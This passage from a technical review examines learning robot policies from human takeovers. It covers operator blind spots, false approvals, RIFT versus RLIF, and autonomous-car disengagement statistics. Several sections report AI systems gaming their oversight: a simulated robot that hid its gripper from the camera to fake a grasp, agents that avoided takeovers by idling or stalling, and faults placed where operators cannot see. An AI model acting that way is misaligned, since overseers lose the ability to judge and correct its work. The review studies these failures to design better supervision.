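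A single camera also gives poor depth information. *SPOT* (2026) tested a humanoid robot's interface with the stereo display removed, and operators had trouble judging the distance between the grippers and the target. They needed several tries and took longer on both tasks. A supervisor with the same flat picture might not notice that a gripper was about to close just short of a carton. Stereo doesn't always improve depth perception, though. It didn't in a study of shipboard cranes that Chen and colleagues reviewed.

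The same review reports that remote manipulation worsened at five or six images per second and became almost impossible below three. A low frame rate can also hide a brief fault. If a carton slips in the gripper for a tenth of a second, video at five images per second has only a 50 percent chance of capturing the slip. At 30 images per second, about three images would show it.

### Delay

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) measured how delay affects fine control. Operators took an average of about 13 seconds to move a simulated robot hand to a 2-centimeter target with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds of added delay, and 62 seconds with 800 milliseconds.

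Delay harms performance more when the task requires faster reactions. In *ExtremControl* (2026), a remotely controlled humanoid returned 80 percent of ping-pong balls without added delay and 20 percent with it, while the time to stack cubes rose only from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that control of a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

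For a supervisor, delay mainly makes takeovers late. If the video takes 200 milliseconds to arrive and the takeover command takes another 200 to reach the robot, a policy running at 30 steps per second takes 12 extra steps, beyond those it takes while the operator reacts. EIL's window can account for the delay if it is constant.

Delay may also discourage takeovers. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), a two-second round-trip delay lowered the success rate of an assembly step from 90 to 65 percent. An operator who expects to steer that badly has good reason to let a mediocre policy continue. In MILE's terms, the slow connection raises the takeover cost, so non-intervention is weaker evidence of approval.

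### Force, touch and sound

Video conveys force poorly, and many control devices don't convey it at all. *FACTR* (2025) notes that leader-follower systems, in which the operator moves one arm and the robot's arm copies it, often lack force feedback.

Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, had 15 people use two robot hands to move a paper cup that creased easily. The operators wore a headset and had no touch feedback. In some trials the headset showed the force on each fingertip as a color or an arrow. The table gives the results of 45 trials per display.

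| Force display | Success | Cup deformed | Cup dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Color | 31.1% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Arrow | 35.6% | 13.3% | 51.1% |

With the arrows, people crushed far fewer cups but dropped more, perhaps because they had become too cautious. The display made success more likely, but most attempts still failed.

Other studies found that people use too much force when they can't feel it. Users of *Prometheus* (2025) gripped an egg with about 36 percent less force when they had force feedback. In a gear-assembly test in *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), an operator with only stereo images completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 93 when the interface also displayed force and touch. Force feedback can also make up for poor depth information, as in *ACE-F* (2025), where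 operators used the feel of contact to judge depth when they stacked objects.

A robot can also complete a task with much more force than the task requires. In the Maniformer experiments, an experienced operator opened a door using two kinds of robot control. In representative runs, the contact force peaked at 120.5 newtons when the robot held rigidly to its commanded path and 34.6 newtons when it yielded to contact. A supervisor relying on a camera might see little difference between the two and could intervene in neither.

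There is less evidence about sound. Chen and colleagues note that sounds attract attention but fade quickly from memory. They describe an experiment in which drone operators reacted faster to a vibrating wristband than to a visual alert. This suggests people notice problems sooner through a second sense, but a designed alert is easier to recognize than the sound of a straining motor. The experiment doesn't show how many faults a supervisor misses when the video is silent.

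### The bruise that appears a day later

Some damage can't appear in the video because it isn't visible yet. In *Classification Learning of Latent Bruise Damage to Apples*, apple bruises were practically invisible to the naked eye one hour after impact. *Deep spectral–spatial learning for robust bruise detection and internal damage estimation* reports that the flesh often turns brown during the first day without any visible change in the peel.

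*Design and experimental investigation of the grasping system* tested a soft, air-driven gripper on 48 tomatoes, 16 at each of three pressures. The gripper held each tomato for five seconds, and the researchers then stored the fruit.

| Air pressure | Held without dropping | Damaged at once | Browned within 72 hours | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kPa | 88% | 0% | 0% | 6–7 days |
| 100 kPa | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4–6 days |
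| 120 kPa | 100% | 12.5% | 18.75% | 3–5 days |

At the highest pressure, two tomatoes were visibly damaged immediately and three had browned within 72 hours, so at least one that browned had looked undamaged at first. The groups were small, so the damage rates are rough. But the gripper dropped tomatoes only at the lowest pressure, where it did no lasting damage, so preventing the drops an operator can see requires more pressure, while preventing the hidden damage requires less.

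Suppose a robot arm packs 1,000 tomatoes under remote supervision, 500 with a gentle grip and 500 with a hard one. At rounded rates from the experiment, 60 of the gently gripped tomatoes slip and none of the others do, but 95 of the hard-gripped tomatoes have a bruise the next day. The two grips look the same on video, and the operator takes over immediately after every slip.

Of the 940 grips without a takeover, 95 (about 10 percent) are false approvals. The table shows what the main methods would record, assuming that EIL's window includes the grip and RLIF's penalty falls on it.

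| Method | Gentle grip | Hard grip |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | 440 "good enough", 60 "bad" | 500 "good enough" |
| RLIF | average reward of −0.12 | reward of 0, the maximum |
| MILE | operator takes over 12% of the time | operator never takes over |
| HG-DAgger | learns from 60 corrections, discards the rest | no label |
| Success label at packing | success, including rescued tomatoes | 500 successes |

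RLIF trains the robot to use the hard grip, because only the gentle one leads to a takeover. EIL has 60 labels against the gentle grip and none against the hard one.

MILE could explain the lack of takeovers by supposing that the operator expected a gentle grip. That would be correct, but nothing in the log favors this explanation over approval. Suppose that an operator model instead assumes an 84 percent chance of a takeover when a grip is unacceptable and a 2 percent chance when it is fine. Each uninterrupted hard grip then multiplies the odds that the grip was acceptable by

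$$\frac{1-0.02}{1-0.84} \approx 6.1$$

The correct factor is 1, because the operator would have done nothing in either case.

HG-DAgger avoids the false approvals by discarding the uninterrupted steps. But it still learns from the operator's 60 corrections, and an operator who can't feel the tomato may also squeeze it too hard, so the corrections can be wrong for the same reason as the approvals.

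Judging by outcomes works only if the company waits for the right outcome. If it labels success at packing, every hard grip counts as good, whereas an inspection the next day would count 95 of them as failures. To use that inspection, the company would have to trace each tomato back to its run and delay training by at least a day.

### Random gaps and fixed blind spots

An unreliable connection can hide faults at random. *TEAR* (2026) simulated a connection that lost data packets while an operator steered a robot. Moderate loss had little effect on the success rate, but severe loss lowered it.

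Suppose random video dropouts hide 20 percent of bad grips and the operator catches the rest immediately. RLIF's average reward for a bad grip is then −0.8, still below the 0 for a good grip. The typical error in that average shrinks with more data, from about 0.04 after 100 bad grips to 0.004 after 10,000.

With a fixed blind spot, the operator catches none of these grips, so their average reward is 0 after 100 grips and still 0 after 10,000. More data makes a statistical model more confident in the wrong answer. Adding a second operator doesn't help if both use the same interface.

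A gap in the operator's view is random only if it is unrelated to what the robot is doing. A wireless dead spot behind a shelf would interrupt the video whenever the robot reached for the back row, so the operator would never see faults there and the robot would treat them as approved. A carton that always hides the gripper at the moment of contact has the same effect.

Errors can also harm a policy even when they cancel out across the whole dataset. The Maniformer team added constant errors to the joint angles recorded in each demonstration. Although the errors averaged zero overall, the trained policy succeeded in only 20 percent of trials, compared with 63.3 percent for a policy trained on clean data. When a quarter of the data was clean and the rest had errors that didn't cancel, the success rate was 66.7 percent.

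These were sensor errors, so the result doesn't show what effect false approvals would have. But it does suggest trying a small set of carefully checked runs before discarding a large, flawed log. For the tomatoes, that could mean inspecting a random sample the next day.

### Dropping labels the operator couldn't judge

A learning method can avoid counting non-intervention as approval wherever the operator lacked the necessary information. In the shelf example, suppose the carton hides the gripper from the only camera during steps 45 to 55. Dropping the labels for those 11 steps would remove 6 of EIL's 16 false approvals, including the one on the off-center grip. It would also remove 5 correct labels, from steps 45 to 49.

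For the tomatoes, the operator could judge the arm's path but never the grip force, so all 940 uninterrupted grips would count as approval of the path but not of the force. EIL gives each action a single score. It would need a separate score for force, and the log would contain no data to train it on.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a similar problem in theory, where people rate an AI system's behavior after observing only part of it. If the learner knows what people could observe and accounts for it, their feedback sometimes determines how they value the behavior, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains whatever the learner does. The analysis covers ratings, not takeovers, but grip force seems to leave this kind of ambiguity too, since the log is the same whether or not the operator minds bruises.

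This remedy also works only for blind spots that a developer knows about. Having the operator watch through the robot's own cameras seems like a shortcut, and the Maniformer team recommends it for demonstrations when something is hidden or out of view. In their experiment, the robot had to use its nearer arm to reach for a block that lay outside its initial view. Policies trained by an operator who could see the block directly chose the correct arm 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the operator used the robot's view and searched for the block first, the policies chose correctly every time.

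When the operator and the policy share a camera view, the policy has the information behind the operator's choices. But they also share the same visual blind spots, which makes the operator's non-intervention weaker evidence of approval. A separate camera for the operator would reveal more faults, but the policy might then be penalized for faults it cannot detect.

### Using force sensors as a second judge

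A force sensor can detect a damaging grip that a remote operator cannot see. *Learning-Based Slip Detection for Robotic Fruit Grasping and Manipulation under Leaf Interference* describes a gripper tuned to keep its contact pressure below 0.31 megapascals, the limit that earlier research gives for irreversible damage to Fuji apples. A learning method could use such a limit to label a grip "bad" even when the operator did not intervene. *End-Effector Technologies for Fruit Harvesting Robots*, a review, reports that force feedback has reduced the damage done by rigid grippers.

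With a suitable limit, the sensor would mark all 500 hard grips as bad, including the 405 that left no bruise. The company probably wants this, since those grips carried the same risk.

Finding the safe limit takes the most work. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* describes tests of how much force or finger movement a gripper needed to lift light bulbs, eggs, bread and fruit, done before it handled them. The researchers used those values as safe limits, but the force needed to lift an object may still damage it.

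The right limit also depends on what happens to the fruit later. In *The use of CT scan imaging technique to determine pear bruise level*, pear bruising ranged from 0.09 percent at 70 newtons and 5 days of storage to 45 percent at 130 newtons and 15 days. The tomatoes gripped at 100 kilopascals had no visible damage and didn't brown within 72 hours, but they had a shorter shelf life. A limit based on how fruit looks on the first day would have allowed that grip.

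### Showing the intended motion

A remote operator usually can't see what the robot is about to do, so MILE assumes the operator predicts it when deciding whether to intervene. A display could show the planned motion instead. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which drivers of a remote robot saw its simulated response to their commands without delay. They finished 17 percent faster than drivers with a standard display and had a fifth as many collisions. The new display also showed obstacles in three dimensions from a viewpoint behind the robot, so the simulated response may explain only part of the improvement.

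These drivers saw previews of their own commands. Cai and colleagues' driving simulator instead showed a preview of a learned policy's path, but their method also trained on the predicted states, so the benefit of the display alone is unclear.

A preview gives the operator one more thing to watch, and it can be wrong. If a carton shifts after the software has drawn the path, the operator has approved a motion that the robot won't carry out. A preview of the path also can't show whether the robot will squeeze the tomatoes too hard, because the fingers follow nearly the same path in a gentle grip and a hard one. The display would have to show the planned force as well, and the operator would have to know how much force a tomato can take.

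## Policies that avoid takeovers without doing the task well

In the tomato example, the takeover penalty favored the hard grip because the operator couldn't feel the force. But a similar problem can arise even when the operator sees everything. If a policy's only objective is to avoid takeovers, any behavior the operator tolerates satisfies it, including behavior that never completes the task.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, argue that avoiding takeovers is usually necessary for a policy to do a task well, but often not sufficient. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, their other account of the same method, works out what takeovers alone leave undetermined.

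### Where a policy spends its time

The geometry starts from state-action visitation, the share of its time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Early steps count slightly more than late ones because of the discount factor γ:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Let φ(s,a) be the chance that the operator takes over when the robot takes action a in state s. The expected takeover rate is then a weighted sum:

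$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is a linear function of the visitation, so doubling the time spent on an action doubles that action's contribution to the rate.

In a hypothetical example, a robot carries cups of tea across a busy room. The operator takes over at half of the steps where the robot passes too close to someone, and at no other steps. The owner's real goal, which the learner never sees, is for the robot to hand over cups, and each step spent doing so earns 1 point.

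| Policy | How it spends its time | Takeover rate | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in a hurry | 55% crossing the room, 20% too close to people, 25% handing over cups | 10% | 0.25 |
| Deliver carefully | 80% crossing the room, 20% handing over cups | 0 | 0.20 |
| Stand still | 100% standing | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 100% circling in an empty corner | 0 | 0 |

The takeover rate is linear, so mixing two policies averages their rates, weighted by how often each is used. A robot that tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to deliver in a hurry or carefully has a rate of 5 percent. A robot that delivers carefully in one run out of ten and stands still in the other nine has a rate of zero, like the three takeover-free policies in the table, and so do infinitely many other mixtures. Geometrically, the possible visitations form a many-sided solid, and a linear function reaches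 its minimum at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face. The minimal-takeover set consists of the policies whose visitations lie on that part of the surface.

When it is possible to avoid takeovers entirely, a policy does so if, in every state it reaches, it chooses only actions that still allow the robot to avoid every later takeover. Takeovers therefore rule out some actions but don't rank the rest.

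How much this matters depends on the takeovers' informativeness. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in real reward between two members of the set:

$$\max_{d,\,d'\in D_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\bigr)\,r^*(s,a)$$

Here $D_{\min}$ is the minimal-takeover set and $r^*$ is the real reward. When the gap is small, takeovers are informative, because any policy in the set is almost as good as the best one in it. The tea robot's gap is 0.20, the entire value of careful delivery, so the robot cannot learn from takeovers whether to deliver the tea.

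RLIF gives every step without a takeover the same reward, zero, so its reward doesn't distinguish between policies that avoid takeovers. Luo and colleagues' learner builds on a method that adds a small bonus for varied actions to keep the robot exploring. Among policies that avoid takeovers, only this bonus differs, so the learner favors the one that acts most randomly.

### Letting an earlier policy choose

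Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to use what the robot knew before anyone supervised it. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the takeover penalty and adds a cost for straying from a prior policy, $\pi_0$, which may come from demonstrations, simulation or hand-written rules. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right]$$

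The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The constant ω sets the strength of the prior's influence, and when ω = 0, RIFT is equivalent to RLIF.

Suppose the tea robot makes one choice at the start of each run, and hurrying always leads to one takeover. RIFT multiplies each option's prior probability by $e^{-c/\omega}$, where c is the number of takeovers the option causes, and rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

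| Option | Prior policy | RLIF with a small bonus for variety | RIFT, ω = 0.1 | RIFT, ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver carefully | 50% | 33% | 83% | 50% |
| Deliver in a hurry | 40% | about 0 | about 0 | 40% |
| Stand still | 8% | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Circle | 2% | 33% | 3% | 2% |

Policies trained with RLIF, or with RIFT at a small ω, both stop hurrying. The RLIF policy then chooses evenly among the remaining options, while the RIFT policy keeps the prior's preference for delivery. When ω is 100, the takeover penalty has little effect on the RIFT policy.

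For any ω above zero, the best policy under RIFT's objective draws fewer takeovers than the prior did, unless the prior was already at the minimum, but it is not guaranteed to do the task better. Pronovost and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for choosing within the set is wrong for some goal. For example, a preference for delivery would be a mistake if the owner had wanted a robot that patrols in circles.

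They also derive a condition under which penalizing takeovers moves a policy toward an expert's behavior, at least for a small change in the reward. The robot's current takeover rate has to be higher than the rate at which the same operator would take over from the expert's policy. A tea robot that hurries meets this condition because its takeover rate is 10 percent, while the rate for an expert who delivers carefully is zero. A robot that stands still doesn't meet it because both rates are zero, so more supervision of the same kind will never get it moving.

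### The lander that would not land

The main experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. All the operators were programs whose only control was an emergency stop, so the results are much stronger evidence about how the learning methods behave than about how people supervise.

In the threshold sweep, the operator used a policy that had already mastered the task to score the lander's actions, and stopped the run when an action scored more than B points below the best one. Pronovost and colleagues tried B = 5 (lenient), 3 and 1 (strict). The prior policy, which they cloned from demonstrations, landed successfully about half the time. RLIF did well only with the strict operator. RIFT outperformed RLIF at every threshold, and by more when the operator was more lenient. The best ω was also higher with more lenient operators, although values within about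 a factor of ten of it worked nearly as well. The researchers chose the three thresholds based on RLIF's performance, so the sweep shows that leniency can make RLIF perform poorly, but not how often real operators are that lenient.

Some arithmetic shows why the threshold matters so much. An operator with threshold B accepts a loss of up to B points at every step, and with a discount of 0.99 those losses can add up to

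$$\frac{B}{1-0.99} = 100\,B$$

For B = 5 that is 500 points, while a successful landing requires a score of only 200. In the worst case, this operator could catch every action past the threshold and still let a very poor policy run.

In another test, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the threshold with rules a person could state. They plotted an expert's flights and had the operator stop the lander whenever it entered a region the expert never visited, such as a range of vertical speeds. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, RLIF by staying away from the ground and RIFT by landing. RLIF's policies also varied considerably between training runs, as the geometry predicts when many policies satisfy the goal equally well.

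When the prior given to RIFT consisted of rules that covered only horizontal movement, some of its landers crashed because no rule discouraged hitting the ground. The prior narrowed the choice of policies but didn't make up for everything the operator ignored.

When Pronovost and colleagues widened the vertical-speed rule until it penalized the expert's own descents, RIFT's landers still came down, but more slowly than the expert or the prior ever had. Some circled back for a second attempt. RLIF's landers again stayed away from the ground.

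### Late, missed and needless stops

The next table gives success rates on Lunar Lander with unreliable operators. The delays are apparently in simulation steps.

| Operator | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of stops | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of stops | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 80% of good runs needlessly | 47% | 92% |
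| Stops 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's figures are rough, with margins of about 20 percentage points in most rows, so only its collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT's figures are much steadier. Needless stops eventually hurt RIFT's performance because each one ends the run, so the learner sees few complete landings.

RIFT does surprisingly well with an operator who misses 99 percent of stops, but this operator makes an independent decision at each step. If a fault lasts 100 steps, the chance of at least one stop is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. A person who has left the room would miss all 100 steps. The test is therefore evidence that RIFT can handle scattered lapses, while the horizontal-only rules more closely match an operator who never checks for a certain kind of fault.

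Pronovost and colleagues also looked for conditions that would make RIFT fail, and found three:

- They trained a prior from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. It succeeded about as often as the cloned prior, roughly half the time, but RIFT gained little over RLIF because the prior repeated what the takeovers had already conveyed.
- They used a random policy as the prior. Staying near it did more harm than having no prior at all.
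- They set ω to 100, and the policy stayed close to the prior and didn't improve.

The first case matters most for a company that repeatedly retrains its robots on takeovers. If it uses each new policy as the next prior, the prior may gradually lose what the original policy learned from demonstrations. Keeping the original policy as the prior would be a sensible precaution, though these experiments didn't test it.

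A small programming choice can also unintentionally teach a policy to avoid takeovers. Because an emergency stop ends the run, a programmer might set the value of everything after it to zero in the learning algorithm. When Pronovost and colleagues tried this without a takeover penalty, the policy still learned to avoid stops because each one cut off all future reward, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed the problem by including the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

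### Three ways to satisfy the operator and fail the owner

A policy can avoid takeovers by being idle or timid, by making mistakes just within the operator's tolerance, or by making them where the operator doesn't look. The evidence for each of these differs.

The clearest evidence of idle behavior is RLIF's lander, which stayed in the air. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) reports that driving agents that learned from human takeovers also behaved timidly, driving slowly and often yielding at intersections. The paper attributes this to the corrections, since the experts usually slowed the car down to rescue it and the agents learned to do the same. The agents' timidity may therefore have come mostly from copying cautious people rather than from avoiding takeovers.

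The idea that a physical robot would learn to idle to avoid takeovers is still an inference. In the closest test, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks with no goal except avoiding disengagements, meaning human takeovers. A person walked nearby with a remote control and took over when the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do so. A neural network learned to predict, from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, how likely a disengagement was at each coming step. The robot followed the plan with the lowest total predicted likelihood of disengagement. The data covered 17.4 kilometers and 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 meters, and the resulting policy outperformed behavior cloning and an earlier reinforcement learning method.

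Kahn and colleagues conclude that a robot that learns to avoid disengagement will do the desired task. However, their robot chose only its heading, so it apparently couldn't stop, and staying on the sidewalk was most of the task. But a robot that turned around and drove back the way it came would not have set off any of the three disengagement triggers. LaND is good evidence for a narrower claim, that avoiding takeovers can suffice when the robot's design rules out idle policies.

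Another simulated task, Half Cheetah, supports the idea that a policy can have faults just within the operator's tolerance. The task is to make a two-legged figure run fast. RLIF's runner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster and more efficiently. A takeover penalty stops correcting a policy once its behavior is within the operator's tolerance, but it doesn't push the policy toward the limit. Another incentive, such as a reward for speed, could do that. Ben accepts cartons up to 5 centimeters off their marks. If working faster makes the arm less accurate, a bonus for speed would teach it to drop cartons 4.9 centimeters off. This prediction is based on the objective, and neither the Half Cheetah result nor any of the robot experiments above tests it.

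OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case of a fault that observers couldn't see. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People judged its behavior by comparing pairs of short video clips, and they couldn't tell the difference from that viewpoint. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

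The people in that case were choosing between clips, not taking over from a robot. Letting a robot continue is a weaker signal than choosing a clip, so operators who supervise by takeover are probably no harder to fool. The program in Saunders and colleagues' work that died for points in a corner of the screen exploited a similar gap in a classifier trained on human blocking decisions. RIFT's crashes under the horizontal-only rules are the closest example with emergency stops. All three cases are simulations or games. For physical robots, the prediction that policies will avoid takeovers without doing the task well rests on remote operators' blind spots and on reasoning about the objective.

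In one test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a Pong-playing agent on a reward model built only from judgments collected at the start, which a program supplied in place of people. Sometimes the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. The same argument applies to takeovers, because an operator who has seen the robot stall can start to interrupt stalling, but a log recorded earlier won't include those interruptions.

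### Do strict operators or task rewards solve it?

A defender of takeover penalties can reply that these failures occur because the operators are too lenient. Few people would let a tea robot keep standing in a corner. If the operator also took over whenever the robot stood still or circled, both policies would leave the minimal-takeover set, and the gap of 0.20 would shrink toward zero.

Existing practice partly supports this. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports that operators of HIL-SERL, the task-reward method, also step in when the policy is stuck in a habit that it would take a long time to escape alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants also reacted to stalled progress. Luo and colleagues found that takeovers became rarer as performance on their simulated pen task improved, and their policies for the real peg and cloth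 tasks completed them. But those runs were short enough for an expert user to notice an arm that merely hovered, and the starting demonstrations may have led the robot toward useful behavior that the reward didn't require.

The threshold sweep also supports the defenders, since RLIF improved as the operator became stricter. But RIFT did better even with the strictest operator, so the prior was still useful. Strictness helps only if the operator notices the fault. Halving the tolerance for sideways drift wouldn't have prevented any of the vertical crashes, and a strict operator who can't feel how hard the gripper is squeezing will still let it bruise the tomatoes.

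Supervisors who intervene when a robot stops making progress need a way to measure progress. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates the decision with a learned module that takes over after sustained stagnation, which it detects by estimating the value of continuing. This would catch the circling tea robot, which is always moving but never gets closer to delivering a cup. However, the module needs a basis for its estimate, and this system also trains on a task reward. A human operator can judge progress instead, but must do so consistently on every shift for as long as training lasts.

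The defenders' stronger proposal is to add a task reward. If the tea robot earns a point for each step spent handing over a cup, standing still no longer scores the same as delivering. *EXPO-FT* (2026) reports real-robot training in which the policy earned a reward only for success, and human takeovers fell to zero as it learned to complete the task. The absence of takeovers was evidence of good performance there because an idle robot would have earned no reward.

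The weight on takeovers still needs care. Let the tea robot lose λ points per takeover. Hurrying then scores 0.25 − 0.10λ per step and careful delivery scores 0.20, so the robot hurries unless λ is above 0.5. A very large λ brings idling back while the robot is still clumsy. Suppose that it completes 3 deliveries in 10 attempts, earning one point for each, and that the other 7 attempts end in a takeover. An attempt is worth

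$$0.3 - 0.7\lambda$$

on average. Standing still is worth 0, so trying pays only if λ is below about 0.43. In this example no single value of λ prevents both problems throughout training, and a developer would have to start with a low penalty and raise it as the robot improves.

A task reward also gives up much of the appeal of takeover penalties, which don't require a program that recognizes success. Luo and colleagues chose cloth unfolding partly because such a program is very hard to write for that task. Without one, a developer can train the policy to act more like the human. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) does this by adding a term that imitates the human's actions during takeovers, whereas RIFT keeps the policy close to a prior policy. If the human's actions are mostly emergency braking, as they were for the timid driving agents, imitating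 them can make the policy timid again.

*EXPO-FT* stresses that an accurate success detector is important for reliable performance. A detector that uses the same camera view as the operator could mistake the same fake grasp for a success.

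## Driver disengagements in autonomous vehicles

Road vehicles test implicit approval on a much larger scale than Kahn and colleagues' sidewalk robot did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. Some had nobody at the wheel, but others had a safety driver who could take over. On the road, disengagements include both takeovers and cases where the system itself hands back control.

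Both developers and the public can treat driving without a disengagement as good driving. A developer can train the car by rewarding it for the distance it covers before a takeover, but if the driver misses a fault, the car learns a bad habit. The public can compare companies' safety by their miles per disengagement, but missed faults make a company look safer than it is.

### Distance as a reward

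Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-meter stretch of private road. The researchers worked at Wayve, a British self-driving company, and describe the result as the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) on a real car. Training went as follows:

1. The policy received an image from one camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle. It chose a new steering angle and a target speed, and the software added random noise so that the car would try different things.
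2. Each step earned a reward equal to the car's forward speed.
3. The episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 kilometers per hour.
4. While the driver moved the car back to the center of the lane, the algorithm trained on the stored experience.

Takeovers carried no penalty. They cost the car only the reward it would have earned by continuing. If it takes T steps to reach a takeover and $v_t$ is the speed at step t, the episode is worth

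$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t v_t$$

At a constant speed v, with the published discount γ = 0.9, an endless drive is worth 10v. A drive that ends after 10 steps is worth about 6.5v, and one that ends after 50 steps about 9.9v. If the car takes ten steps per second, 50 steps last five seconds, so a takeover that far away has almost no effect on what the car does now. This discount is adequate for a slow car that drifts out of its lane, but not for a mistake that takes longer to cause trouble.

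Rewarding speed prevents one failure of RLIF, in which a robot that stands still gets the top score, because a stationary car earns nothing. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that a car trained this way implicitly learns to avoid crashes, because they shorten the distance it covers. But a car that passes too close to a cyclist keeps its full reward if the driver doesn't intervene. Kendall and colleagues note that the car might learn to avoid difficult maneuvers, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic.

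The table gives the best result for each policy on the 250-meter road. The last two rows differ in whether the policy used the raw camera image or a compressed version of it.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Disengagements in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Learned, raw image | 35 | 298.8 m | 1 |
| Learned, compressed image | 11 | 195.5 m | 0 |

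The best policy trained for only 15 minutes. The comparison with the two untrained policies is good evidence that it learned to follow the lane, but weak evidence of how often it would fail. A policy that needs a takeover every 83 meters on average would still drive 250 meters without one about 5 percent of the time.

The safety driver took over when the car had left its lane and could not recover. Non-intervention therefore meant that the car could still recover, which is a low standard. Kendall and colleagues found in their simulator that ending episodes more conservatively produced a better policy, much as RLIF did better with stricter operators.

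Their system also had an "undo" command for takeovers that weren't the policy's fault, such as when another driver wanted to use the road. It deleted the episode from the training data and restored the policy to its earlier state. But the driver had no command to report a fault that hadn't led to a takeover.

Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved. If a car averages 30 miles per hour, takes ten steps per second and needs one takeover every 1,000 miles, it goes 1.2 million steps between takeovers, and nearly all of its experience is implicit approval. They concluded that a car that drives better than people would probably need a more effective reward.

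### What California counted

From 2014, California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered tests with and without a driver. In tests with a safety driver, companies had to report a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. They reported the type of road, the cause, and whether the driver or the system had initiated the disengagement. They also reported how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

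The reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV, companies did not have to include tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They could also leave out systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale, the lowest level at which the system does all of the driving under some conditions. Cars operating under a deployment permit were exempt, so a company's most mature service could drop out of the reports.

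In *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, Consumer Watchdog used some of the early figures to argue that the cars still needed human drivers. Waymo, then part of Google, reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,128 miles. Delphi, a car-parts maker, reported 178 in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars look almost 300 times better.

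A gap that large probably reflects some real difference, but the figures can't show how much. The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

Part of the difficulty is the definition of a disengagement. A company had to decide whether "safe operation" had required each takeover, but a driver who takes over early never finds out whether it was necessary. The DMV's later *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule describes it as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the text of the regulation. If some companies used the broader reading and others the narrower one, their totals measured different things.

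### How the better company can look worse

Suppose two companies each test their cars for 100,000 miles. Company A tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt. Company B tells its drivers to give the car time to correct itself. An error here means driving that a careful reviewer would call unacceptable.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the cars | 50 | 120 |
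| Errors that lead to a takeover | 48 | 60 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 152 | 5 |
| All takeovers | 200 | 65 |
| Miles per takeover | 500 | 1,538 |
| Errors without a takeover | 2 | 60 |

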